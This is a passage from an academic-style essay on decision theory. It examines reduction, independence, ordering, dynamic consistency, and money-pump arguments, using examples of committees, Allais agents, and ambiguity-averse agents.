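This agent wants the toss now. An agent who took the square root of the later expected utility, instead of squaring it, would get 1.748 for the late toss and 1.732 for the early one, and so would rather wait. An agent who carried the expected utility back unchanged would not care about the timing. Faria uses a preference for waiting to represent hope. In one example, a holidaymaker who forgot to check the price of a car park puts off finding out, to avoid spoiling the holiday.

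Some people want early news only because they can use it. For example, a diner who has bought a lottery ticket wants to know the result before deciding whether to order steak. The Kreps–Porteus theory also covers people who cannot use the news. Faria shows that the theory preserves dynamic consistency and separability but violates reduction, because the agent values the two tosses differently even though both give the same chances of the same payments.

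Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, separates reduction from compound independence, the principle that replacing a second-stage lottery with a better one improves the whole. Together with continuity, the two principles imply expected utility, but each alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. Segal thinks the evidence suggests that people violate reduction but satisfy compound independence.

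Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, builds on this approach. Suppose someone shows the common ratio effect, preferring $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They are now offered the 20% chance in two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that gives an 80% chance of $4,000. They first replace the second stage with the sure sum they find equally good, say $2,800. The whole lottery is then as good to them as a 25% chance of $2,800, which is worse than a 25% chance of $3,000 and therefore worse than a one-stage 20% chance of $4,000. They would pay to have the lottery resolved in one stage, although the final odds are the same.

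Unlike the agents of Kreps and Porteus, this person does not care whether the single draw happens early or late. Dillenberger thinks that real people often care both when a result comes and whether it comes all at once, like a student who wants an exam result soon but not one question at a time. In an experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues, people committed to a fixed investment for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result of every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final total.

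Dillenberger also proves that, for a broad class of such preferences, someone can split any lottery into enough stages to make it almost as unattractive as getting the worst prize for certain. An adviser who controlled the flow of news could therefore lead a client to reject an excellent investment without changing its odds.

If the outcomes are left as they are, neither theory accommodates a committee with Diamond's preference. Suppose the committee ranks A and B equally. By compound independence, replacing A with B on one branch of a coin toss makes no difference, so the toss is no better than getting B for certain. If the timing of a single toss doesn't matter either, the committee can never prefer a toss to both A and B. In the Kreps–Porteus theory, A and B have the same utility, so any lottery between them also has that utility, whenever it is resolved. These ways of rejecting reduction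 accommodate Allais preferences but not the product committee's. They don't accommodate the unanimity committee either, because both theories assume that the agent has an ordering.

### Everything relevant in the consequence

The committee could keep the axioms and redescribe the outcomes, as Gustafsson did for Machina's mother, treating "Bobbie gets the good after a fair toss" as a separate consequence. Hammond welcomes this. Amartya Sen had argued that judging acts by their consequences leaves out part of a moral assessment, even if the consequences include the value of actions and the violation of rights. Hammond replied that anything left out can be added to the consequences, and that the debate should be about what belongs there.

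Hammond's own theory of social choice leaves room for fairness. It describes a social consequence by listing everything ethically relevant to each person, so a loser's personal consequence could be "got nothing after a fair chance", which is better than "got nothing because nobody considered me". The theory requires society to consider only each person's probabilities of their own consequences, so it makes no difference whether one person's luck depends on another's.

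If consequences may include the path taken, the argument for an ordering no longer works against the unanimity committee. Suppose consequences include the options the committee has refused. The tree that offers the better hotel (A+) today leads to A+, "A after refusing A+" or "B after refusing A+". The tree that offers the basic hotel (A) today leads to A, "A+ after refusing A" or "B after refusing A". These trees have no consequence in common, so Hammond's consequentialism does not constrain how the committee's choices in one relate to its choices in the other.

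Redescribing outcomes can make expected utility theory just as empty. If every outcome of a lottery p includes the fact that it came from p, each can be given the utility V(p), where V represents the agent's ranking of whole lotteries. The expected utility of p is then V(p), whatever V is. Even someone who preferred a 10% chance of a prize to a 20% chance would maximise expected utility.

Decision theorists noticed this danger early. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Raiffa's complaint that if regret counts as part of an outcome, "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Amos Tversky's conclusion that without constraints on redescription, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

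Hammond's unrestricted domain keeps the theorem from being empty, but only by requiring choices in impossible trees, like those that Alice and Bob's richer outcomes produced. Savage's theory has a similar problem, because it assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in all states. If anxiety about a gamble is part of an outcome, some act must produce that anxiety even though its outcome is certain. According to Faria, the philosopher John Broome accepts that such acts may be causally impossible, but replies that the expected utility formula could be true even without them. This reply is harder for Hammond to use, because he derives the formula from choices in impossible trees.

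Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, defines consequentialism relative to a "consequence structure", which specifies what a player cares about. Suppose you are leaving an argument with Barbara, and would slam the door only if you believed she would have shouted had you stayed. You are a consequentialist if consequences include what Barbara would have done, but not if they include only what people actually do. Someone who applies Hammond's theorem to a committee therefore has to specify what counts as a consequence before asking whether the committee violates the axioms.

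### Limits on redescription

In 1991 Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He thought a difference in fairness met this test. One objection was that fairness is a property of the procedure and depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Broome replied that an outcome includes everything that happens in a state of the world, before the toss as well as after it, and can have properties that depend on mere possibilities, just as a ship that decays under the sea without ever burning is still flammable. Faria reports that Broome later changed his mind about including Diamond's fairness in the outcomes.

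Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" is ambiguous. It may mean only that a preference fits the agent's other attitudes, or it may mean that the agent has good reason for those attitudes. Broome's principle excludes very little on the weaker reading. To apply it on the stronger one, we must already know whether a lost chance is a good reason to choose Atlanta, which is what Gustafsson and the couple's defenders disagree about.

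James Dreier objects that an observer can always invent a reason that would make a choice rational, even if it was not the agent's reason. The corresponding alternative is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best available principle but note that it is hard to apply. We can ask people whether they fear regret, but they may not know whether they distinguish between two ways of winning nothing in an Allais problem.

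They also find that many redescriptions are incomplete. The usual defence of the Allais choices adds regret to the outcome in which someone turns down a certain million and gets nothing. But someone who takes the million may also feel regret on learning that the gamble would have paid five million. The verdict then depends on the relative strength of the two regrets. Baccelli and Mongin tested the defence against existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that it could preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he grants that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

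A further objection is that redescription often saves an axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest takes the middle of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller slice when offered only the smaller two. This violates the pairwise rule from Hammond's proof, because the guest rejects the middle slice in favour of one that was also available before. If the description of each slice includes the other slices on the plate, the two menus have no options in common and the rule doesn't apply. The rule does still apply if we describe the slices by rank, although Baccelli and Mongin say it doesn't. The guest takes the second-largest slice both times, as the rule requires, and would violate it by taking the largest of two.

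A committee that values fairness can use a description of this kind. A coin toss, a die roll or drawing straws can each lead to "Bobbie won after an even chance", so the committee must treat these procedures alike and cannot invent a new outcome whenever its choices conflict. The description therefore sets a standard that the committee could fail to meet, although the problem of impossible trees remains.

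The unanimity committee has no such description, because its members enjoy the basic hotel exactly as much whether or not they have turned down the better one. Under both Broome's principle and Dreier's, "A" and "A after refusing A+" are therefore the same outcome. The committee remembers A+ only to avoid a loss. It can count that memory as part of the consequence only if its members come to care about the refusal itself. Otherwise it has to reject separability openly.

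## Whether giving up ordering costs less than giving up independence

Someone who rejects Hammond's conclusion can give up independence, as the product committee does, or ordering, as the unanimity committee does. In the 1980s most critics gave up independence, because the Allais choices violate it. In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that they had chosen the wrong axiom. He claimed that agents who keep an ordering but violate independence make incoherent choices in decision trees, while agents without an ordering can avoid this. McClennen and Hammond replied in the same journal. According to the *Editors' Note* to the exchange, McClennen would rather give up independence than ordering, and Hammond opposes weakening expected utility theory at all.

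### Replacing an option with its equal

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, explains Seidenfeld's argument about sophisticated choosers with a variant of Seidenfeld's tree and an agent with the usual Allais preferences. This agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

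The agent first chooses to go up or down. Going down costs a small amount, say $10. An event with probability 0.11 then determines whether the agent gets a second choice.

| First move | If the event occurs, a choice between | If it does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $1 million, or the gamble | Nothing |
| Down | The gamble less the fee, or nothing less the fee | Nothing less the fee |

After going up, the agent would take the million, so going up gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. After going down, it would take the gamble, so going down gives it a 10% chance of $5 million less the fee. It prefers the second prospect, so it goes down.

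The agent is then certain to regret this move, at least for a while. If the event does not occur, it has paid the fee for nothing. If the event occurs, it holds the gamble minus the fee when it could have had the million, which it now prefers. McClennen answered that the regret need not last. The gamble may pay $5 million, and the agent knows it would not have won that much by going up.

Seidenfeld's main objection doesn't depend on regret. The agent finds some certain sum exactly as good as the gamble. Rabinowicz suggests six or seven hundred thousand dollars, so this example uses $650,000. If this sum, still less the fee, replaces the gamble on the lower branch, then at the second choice the agent considers the new option exactly as good as the old one. But going down now leads to an 11% chance of $650,000 less the fee, which is plainly worse than an 11% chance of $1 million, so the agent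 goes up.

Swapping two tied options at the second node has reversed the choice at the first. This violates Seidenfeld's principle of dynamic substitution, which requires an acceptable plan to stay acceptable when the agent replaces one move with another they find equally good.

The product committee violates the principle too. Suppose it can take a city break worth 2.3 to each member, with a product of 5.29, or toss a coin. Tails leads to the mountains, worth (1, 4). Heads leads to a choice between the seaside, worth (4, 1), and staying at home, worth (1, 1). The committee would choose the seaside, so the toss gives each member an expected utility of 2.5, with a product of 6.25. The committee therefore tosses the coin. The seaside and the mountains tie, since each has a product of 4. But if the mountains replace the seaside on heads, the toss leads to the mountains for certain, and the committee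 takes the city break instead.

### Levi's rule of admissibility

Seidenfeld contrasted these agents with those who follow a rule proposed by Isaac Levi. Levi's agent may have several probability functions and several utility functions that it has not ruled out. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one pairing of these probability and utility functions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for choice rules of this form in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

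For a committee whose members agree on the probabilities, the pairs can simply be the members' own utility functions. Levi's rule then admits any option that some member likes best. This is stricter than admitting every option that no other option unanimously beats. Add a holiday by a lake to the better seaside hotel (A+) and the mountains (B):

| Option | First member | Second member | Unbeaten under unanimity? | Admissible under Levi's rule? |
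|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lake | 0.9 | 1.4 | Yes | No |

The first member prefers the lake to B and the second prefers it to A+, so neither option unanimously beats it. But the lake is nobody's favourite, and it never has the highest weighted average of the two members' utilities. If the first member's utility has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, A+ outscores the lake whenever w is above about 0.27, and B outscores it whenever w is below 0.4, which together cover every possible w.

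A coin toss between A+ and B would be worth (1, 1.5), which both members prefer to the lake. The toss is not on the menu, so unanimity keeps the lake, but Levi's rule still excludes the lake. We also can't use choices between pairs to work out what Levi's rule admits from all three options, because the lake is admissible against A+ alone and against B alone.

Levi's rule satisfies dynamic substitution if two options tie only when they have equal expected utility on every pair the agent considers. Swapping tied options at a later node does not change any plan's expected utility on any pair, so the same plans remain admissible. The basic hotel (A) and B are both admissible when they are the only options, but they do not tie in this sense, so dynamic substitution does not require the committee to treat them as substitutes.

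Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld likewise hold that an agent needs independence to avoid a kind of Dutch book in sequential problems, and they then examine what happens without an ordering. According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Teddy Seidenfeld*, they aim for a single standard for individuals and the cooperative groups those individuals form, which strict Bayesian theory cannot provide.

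### Trees and lists of plans

Levi's rule accepts the same options from A, A+ and B as the unanimity committee does, so it violates Hammond's axioms in the same three trees. Levi therefore has to reject Hammond's step from a tree to a list of plans. Suppose an agent can go left and then choose between 1 and 2, or go right and then choose between 3 and 4. Hammond's consequentialism treats this as one choice from a menu of four options.

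Levi objects that at the first stage the agent can only go left or right. The consequence of going left is facing a choice between 1 and 2, which the agent can try to predict but cannot yet make. We can value acts by their consequences and still deny that going left and then choosing 1 is acceptable exactly when 1 is acceptable from the menu of four options.

In *Orderly Decision Theory*, Hammond (1988) defended ordering in a reply to Seidenfeld and argued that Levi's rule has trouble with sequences of choices. A pair of bets illustrates the trouble. The first pays £15 if it rains tomorrow and loses £10 if it stays dry. The second pays £15 if it stays dry and loses £10 if it rains. Anyone who takes both gains £5 whatever the weather.

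An agent that has not ruled out any chance of rain from 20% to 80% may decline the first bet, because at 20% the bet loses £5 on average. It may then decline the second, which loses £5 on average at 80%. The agent ends up with nothing when it could have had £5 for certain by taking both. If it chose among all four combinations at once, declining both would be inadmissible, because taking both does better at every probability.

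So the agent without an ordering can also choose a dominated plan, but its preferences do not require it to. After declining the first bet, it is equally free to take the second, and it could adopt a policy of doing so if it took the declined bet into account. The Allais agent in Rabinowicz's tree, by contrast, strictly prefers every move it makes.

### Whether the substitution test begs the question

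McClennen objected that dynamic substitution assumes what Seidenfeld needs to prove. Someone who violates independence already denies that tied results are interchangeable on the branches of a lottery, so they have no obvious reason to accept that tied options are interchangeable at choice nodes that a lottery leads to. The product committee can explain its refusal by pointing out that, if tails leads to the mountains, each member has a chance of the preferred holiday only if heads leads to the seaside.

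Seidenfeld answered with a proof that a sophisticated agent with stable preferences must accept the principle. Suppose o and o′ are tied, and let π and π′ be plans that differ only at one later node, where π selects o and π′ selects o′.

1. Offer the agent π, π′ and a clearly worse third plan. Both o and o′ are acceptable at the later node, so both π and π′ are acceptable at the start.
2. If the agent's choices among plans follow an ordering, π and π′ are therefore tied.
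3. Ties are transitive in an ordering, so making several such exchanges also produces a tied plan.
4. An ordering treats tied plans alike, so an exchange never makes an acceptable plan unacceptable.

Rabinowicz thinks the first step fails. Suppose the Allais agent has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between the gamble and $650,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Under the third plan, it is certain to get nothing. The gamble and the $650,000 tie when the agent reaches them, but at the start the plan to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, which the agent prefers to an 11% chance of $650,000. If it can carry out either plan, only the plan to gamble is acceptable.

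This assumes that the agent will follow its plan unless it has a positive reason not to. Rabinowicz considers two other ways to treat the tie. In one, the agent regards both moves as equally likely. It then can't count on completing either π or π′, so it can plan only to reach the node and choose one move or the other. Neither π nor π′ is feasible, so neither is acceptable, and the first step fails again.

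The remaining possibility is to call a plan feasible if the agent might carry it out, and to value it by what will probably happen once the agent starts. Both plans then lead to the same mixture, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of $650,000. Both are acceptable, and the proof's first step holds. But the value of a plan now depends on which other plans are available. If we remove the gamble, the value of the plan to take the $650,000 falls to an 11% chance of that sum. If we remove the $650,000 instead, the value of the plan to gamble rises to a 10% chance of $5 million. The agent then has no reason to rank plans by one fixed ordering, which the rest of the proof requires.

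Seidenfeld replied that this criticism neglects one of his assumptions. Rabinowicz (2000) defends the criticism in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. The dispute is about what it takes for preferences to be stable. The Allais agent's preferences are stable in one sense, since it always finds the gamble and $650,000 equally good when it compares them directly. In his reply, Seidenfeld links present preferences between conditional options, which take effect only if some event occurs, to later preferences between the options themselves. If stability requires these preferences to agree, the Allais agent violates it, but then the assumption is very close to independence.

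### What will happen at the tie

Katie Steele defended Seidenfeld's argument in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010). She considers it much more persuasive than other writers had thought, but she thinks its crux is a different issue, namely how an agent should model its future choices between tied branches.

The product committee shows why this matters. Suppose it can still take the city break for 5.29 or toss the coin, but heads now leads to a choice between the seaside and the mountains. Tails again leads to the mountains. The value of the toss depends on what the committee expects to do on heads:

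| Expected choice on heads | Members' expected utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | (2.5, 2.5) | 6.25 |
| Either, with equal chances | (1.75, 3.25) | 5.69 |
| Mountains | (1, 4) | 4.00 |

The committee should toss the coin if it expects to choose the seaside or to choose at random, and take the city break if it expects to choose the mountains. It can't predict its choice from its preferences, because it ranks the two holidays equally if the coin lands heads. For an agent that satisfies independence, the way it breaks ties never changes the value of an earlier move, so it doesn't need to predict how it will break them.

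This gives independence a practical advantage without relying on dynamic substitution. The advantage is limited, because a product committee with reliable minutes can decide in advance to choose the seaside on heads and then value the toss at 6.25. The unanimity committee also has to predict its choices between options it leaves unranked, because its members care which one they get. Levi's rule removes the problem for exact ties but not for these preference gaps.

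Steele also criticises Hammond's consequentialist argument and offers a sure-loss argument, in the style of a Dutch book over time, that she thinks better achieves his aims. Those aims include defending both ordering and independence, so the sure-loss argument does not favour giving up one rather than the other. Steele observes that Seidenfeld's comparison becomes relevant for people who deny that sure losses matter, and she considers how they might still resist his conclusion.

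### When members disagree about probabilities

The comparison changes when members want the same things but assess the chances differently. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, discuss a group of climate scientists who advise a government on two policies, f and g. A policy is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Success depends on how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide:

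| Policy | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All the scientists give low sensitivity a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for medium sensitivity, m, range from 0 to 2/3, and high sensitivity gets the rest. The example has the structure of Ellsberg's urn. Policy f succeeds with probability 1 − m, which ranges from 1/3 to 1, while every scientist gives g a 2/3 probability of success. Scientists with m below 1/3 prefer f and those with m above 1/3 prefer g, so requiring unanimity leaves the policies unranked.

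Suppose the group will soon learn whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies succeed. Otherwise, each scientist updates by Bayes' rule, dividing the probabilities of low and medium sensitivity by their sum. Policy f now succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 3m) and g with probability 3m/(1 + 3m). A scientist still prefers f exactly when m is below 1/3, so no scientist's preference changes and the group still does not rank the policies.

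This holds generally. As Bastianello and colleagues report, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved that unanimity preferences satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability exactly when the group updates each probability function by Bayes' rule. The result applies to the preferences that all members share, but a group can still combine choices between unranked options badly, as in the two bets on the weather.

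A government that has to choose may want a complete ranking. One proposal is to follow the scientists when they are unanimous and otherwise prefer the policy whose lowest expected utility, across all the scientists, is highest. The group then prefers g today, since the worst probability of success is 2/3 for g and 1/3 for f. If it learns that sensitivity is not high, the worst probability is 1/3 for f and 0 for g, so it prefers f. If it learns that sensitivity is high, the policies tie. The group therefore chooses g today even though it knows that learning whether sensitivity is high will make it either prefer f or be indifferent.

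### Rectangular sets of probabilities

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the condition under which the cautious ranking is dynamically consistent. The set of probabilities has to be rectangular with respect to the news that the group expects. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two possible pieces of news. Take any three probability functions P₀, P₁ and P₂ from the set and combine them as follows:

Q(s) = P₀(E₁) × P₁(s given E₁) + P₀(E₂) × P₂(s given E₂)

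The set is rectangular if it contains every Q obtained in this way. One scientist's view of how likely each piece of news is can then be combined with other scientists' views of what that news would mean.

The climate scientists' set is not rectangular. One of them gives high sensitivity a probability of 2/3, and another gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/3 if sensitivity is not high. Combining these two probabilities gives 1/9 for low, 2/9 for medium and 6/9 for high. No scientist holds this view, since they all give low sensitivity a probability of 1/3.

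Bastianello and colleagues propose adding every such combination to the set, as though new experts had joined the group and could veto a unanimous preference. In the enlarged set, the worst probability of success is 1/3 for f and 0 for g. The cautious group therefore prefers f from the start, and still prefers it after learning that sensitivity is not high.

The change can have the serious drawback of overriding a unanimous preference. Suppose a third policy succeeds only if sensitivity is low. Every scientist gives it a 1/3 chance of success, against 2/3 for g, so they all prefer g. In the enlarged set, however, the worst probability of success is 1/9 for the third policy and 0 for g. The cautious group therefore now prefers the third policy, even though all its original members consider it half as likely to succeed as g.

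Bastianello and colleagues think this reversal appropriately reflects the greater ambiguity that the expected news creates. Ghirardato and his coauthors hold that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. For a committee, the more basic objection is that the enlarged group overrules a preference that all its real members share, for the sake of views that none of them holds.

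Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the conflict arises only if the decision-maker expects exactly the news shown in the analyst's tree. An investor in a drug company may not know whether the company will report that its trial results are poor, report that they are not poor, or publish nothing. A cautious investor may prefer one of two assets after hearing that the results are not poor, and the other after hearing nothing. Whichever asset the investor prefers today, they would still prefer it in one of these cases, so there is no clear inconsistency.

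If the investor expects exactly the news in the analyst's tree, Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires rectangular beliefs, and the investor will not have Ellsberg's preferences in that tree. Hill's approach helps a decision-maker who is unsure what news is coming, but it is less useful to a committee that knows which report it will receive before its next meeting, because the members' actual probabilities may not form a rectangular set.

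### A money pump against complete cautious rankings

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the case against such rankings in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They note that Seidenfeld's 1988 result also applies to agents who dislike ambiguity, but that it requires lotteries with known probabilities, a dominance condition and a strong form of backward induction. Their own argument assumes less about the agent, but still assumes complete and transitive preferences.

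Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin or on whether extraterrestrial life exists, and all bets have the same prize. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on life, and a bet on tails to a bet on no life. Suppose it can also learn whether the answers match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and life exists, or it landed tails and life does not exist.

If the answers match, the bets on heads and life win in the same cases, so they tie, and so do the bets on tails and no life. If the answers do not match, a bet on life wins exactly when the coin landed tails, and a bet on no life wins exactly when it landed heads. An agent that learns the answers do not match must either find tails at least as good a bet as heads or prefer heads. If it finds tails at least as good, then life is at least as good a bet as heads whatever the agent learns, although beforehand it prefers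 heads to life. If it prefers heads, then no life is at least as good a bet as tails whatever it learns, although beforehand it prefers tails to no life.

Suppose the first case applies and the agent holds a bet on heads with a small penalty attached. It can accept a second small penalty to avoid hearing the news, or hear the news and then have the chance to swap its bet for one on life. It knows it would swap whatever the news was, because the penalty would then make its bet worse than the bet on life. Today it still prefers the bet on heads with two penalties to the bet on life, so it accepts the second penalty. By refusing every offer, it could have kept the bet on heads with only one penalty.

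The argument assumes that once the agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on what can still happen. Elga and Gustafsson consider this undemanding, but it is the part of separability that Machina rejects. They also acknowledge that a complete case against such agents would have to answer the many objections to inferring that an agent is irrational because it can be exploited.

The unanimity committee avoids this trap. If one member puts the chance of life at 20% and another at 80%, they disagree about whether heads is a better bet than life, so the committee has no preference that the news could reverse. It gains such a preference if it settles the disagreement by adopting the cautious ranking. Elga and Gustafsson leave the case against incomplete preferences to Gustafsson's separate money pumps, which the committee can escape by taking into account the options it passed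 up.

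## Whether a committee gains by agreeing on fixed weights

A unanimity committee that avoids every money pump may still miss gains that its members could have secured by agreeing on fixed weights in advance.

### Two lopsided offers

Suppose a committee of two starts with nothing, (0, 0), and will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One is worth (3, −1) and the other (−1, 3). Whichever arrives, one member would lose by accepting it, so a committee that requires unanimity at that moment refuses. Before the offer arrives, the members have four plans:

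| Plan | First member's expected utility | Second member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only (3, −1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only (−1, 3) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | 1 | 1 |

Both members would rather accept both offers than refuse both, so they gain by agreeing beforehand to accept whatever comes.

The example is a milder version of one in Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs an argument between the two AI researchers. Wentworth held that a market can be impossible to exploit and still pass up certain gains. For instance, it might refuse both a trade that loses Alice one pepper and gains Bob two mushrooms, and a trade that gains Alice three peppers and loses Bob two mushrooms. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving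 each of them one pepper richer. If they could not trade with each other, they could still agree in advance to accept such trades. Soares imagines two equally likely offers, each of which gives one person $1,000,000 and costs the other $1.

Whether the committee misses the gain depends on when it compares its plans. If it does so before the offer arrives, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) rules out refusing both possible offers. If it first meets after the offer arrives, its tree starts there, and no available option is better for both members than refusing. Even when the committee plans ahead, DSM doesn't ensure that both members gain. The committee may accept only (3, −1), because no other plan is better for both members, and the second member then expects to do worse than with no committee.

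### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

Soares persuaded Wentworth, who generalised the point with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* They argue that a committee with preference gaps has an incentive to sign contracts that leave it with an ordering. In their pizza example, John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
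|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

If both give up these vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. Whether both gain depends on how likely each swap is to come up. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 3/4 chance that they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Without vetoes, John's expected utility rises by 1.25 and David's falls by 0.25, so David would refuse to sign.

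Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The committee gains an anchovy pizza with probability 1/4 and gives one up with probability 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/4. So the overall chance of anchovy stays the same, and a probability of 1/4 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each member's expected utility rises by 0.25.

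The same method applies whenever the committee prefers B to A and has a gap between each of them and C. Suppose it accepts swaps from A to C with probability p and from C to B with probability q. If C becomes more common when both probabilities are 1, the members can lower p until C is as common as before, and if C becomes rarer, they can lower q instead. Either way, the contract moves probability from A to B, which every member prefers.

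Members can keep signing such contracts until no gaps remain. Some pairs may still be unranked, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the committee can treat them as ties. For example, if the draw lets David keep his veto, the committee still does not rank anchovy against pepperoni. But it now prefers both to mushroom, so it acts as though anchovy and pepperoni were tied.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. They point out a tension in it, since the members ignore the future when considering a swap but sign the contract only for the sake of the future.

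### Whether the contract is needed

Thornley objected that the gain comes from changing a poor rule for accepting swaps. With his extended rule, a committee that knows which swaps are coming needs no contract to avoid being left with mushroom. Petersen's results support him, because a committee that already avoids dominated plans cannot make every member better off by committing itself.

Wentworth replied that the offers are often unknown. Thornley answered that if the committee has probabilities for them, his rule still works and the committee can keep its gaps. If it does not foresee the better offer at all, it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences. The contract then makes sense mainly when someone with foresight designs an agent that lacks it. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case, with evolution or the training of an AI system as the designer. Thornley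 thinks that human designers could choose to preserve the gaps instead.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker for a committee that keeps minutes. Its members may not foresee a particular offer, but after refusing a dozen lopsided ones, they can see that every member would have done better if the committee had accepted them.

Thornley also described a case in which commitment does not make a dominated plan less likely. The committee chooses between the basic seaside hotel, A = (1, 0), and the mountains, B = (0, 2), without knowing which of two equally likely trees it is in:

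- In one tree, B leads to a further choice between B and the better seaside hotel, A+ = (2, 1), while A ends the tree.
- In the other, A leads to a further choice between A and the better mountain hotel, B+ = (0.5, 2.5), while B ends the tree.

If the committee picks A with probability p, it misses the chance of an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p). This equals ½ for every p, so committing to A or to B does not change it.

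The members can still gain if the commitment also covers the later choice. A committee that tosses a coin at every gap gives them expected utilities of about 0.69 and 1.19. If it commits to ranking A+ above B and B above A, they get 1 and 1.5. Thornley's example therefore shows only that completing preferences need not reduce the risk of a dominated plan, not that it brings no benefit.

Another reader pointed to changes that nobody can reverse. Suppose David is dead and John is in prison. Both would have preferred John to be free, but they would never have agreed on whether John or David should be the one to survive. A contract like the one for pizza would have to bring David back to life at John's expense, then reverse the exchange. A defender of the contract replied that such a swap has probability zero, so the gap never affects what the pair does. Wentworth made a similar point about Thornley's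 examples, in which the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps. He suspected that the benefits of completion don't show up in small trees because these leave out most of the trades that a larger world would offer.

Thornley conceded that an agent with a gap in its preferences may be indifferent to closing it. But each way of closing a committee's gap favours one of the members, so they are not indifferent and have to bargain over the contract. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the committee may keep a wasteful arrangement if the bargaining fails.

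### Why efficient plans maximise a weighted sum

Call a plan efficient if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. In a finite tree where the committee may also choose its plan at random, every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for an agent that acts on behalf of several people. With two members, the proof is easy to picture:

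1. A finite tree has finitely many plans without randomisation. Plot each as a point, with the first member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis.
2. Choosing between two plans at random gives a point on the line between them. With all such mixtures, the attainable points fill a polygon with no dents.
3. Pick an efficient plan. The points that are better for both members lie above it and to its right, and none of them is in the polygon.
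4. A straight line through the plan's point therefore separates the polygon from those better points. Write the line as w₁x + w₂y = c, with the better points on the side where the sum is larger. Neither weight can be negative, because a large enough gain for that member would then cross the line.
5. No point in the polygon has a larger sum than c, so the plan maximises w₁E[u₁] + w₂E[u₂].

Suppose the members' weights add up to 1. Accepting both offers maximises the weighted sum whenever the first member's weight is between 1/4 and 3/4. The best plan is to accept only (3, −1) if that weight is above 3/4, and only (−1, 3) if it is below 1/4. Refusing both is never best. The members can therefore agree to accept both offers without settling exactly how much each counts.

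Conversely, a plan that maximises a weighted sum of the two members' utilities is efficient if both weights are positive. If the second member's weight is zero, two plans may tie as best for the first member even though the second prefers one of them. The proof that every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum needs randomised plans, which make the set of achievable utility pairs convex. Without them, the lake holiday that Levi's rule excludes would count as efficient, even though no weights make it best.

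### Weights that depend on the tree

The result gives weights for one tree at a time, and Alice and Bob's weights change from one tree to another. It therefore doesn't show that an efficient committee must maximise expected utility with the weighted sum as its utility function, although it seems to.

The couple maximises the product of its expected utilities. If Alice's expected utility is x and Bob's is y, small changes dx and dy change the product by a proportion of dx/x + dy/y. Near the plan it chooses, the couple therefore gives Alice a weight of 1/x and Bob a weight of 1/y, so the partner with the lower expected utility gets more weight.

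| Tree | Chosen plan | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's weight divided by Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of California | Boston | 1/0.40 = 2.5 | 1/0.50 = 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 80% chance of California | California, otherwise Atlanta | 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 | 1/0.82 ≈ 1.2 | 1.78 |

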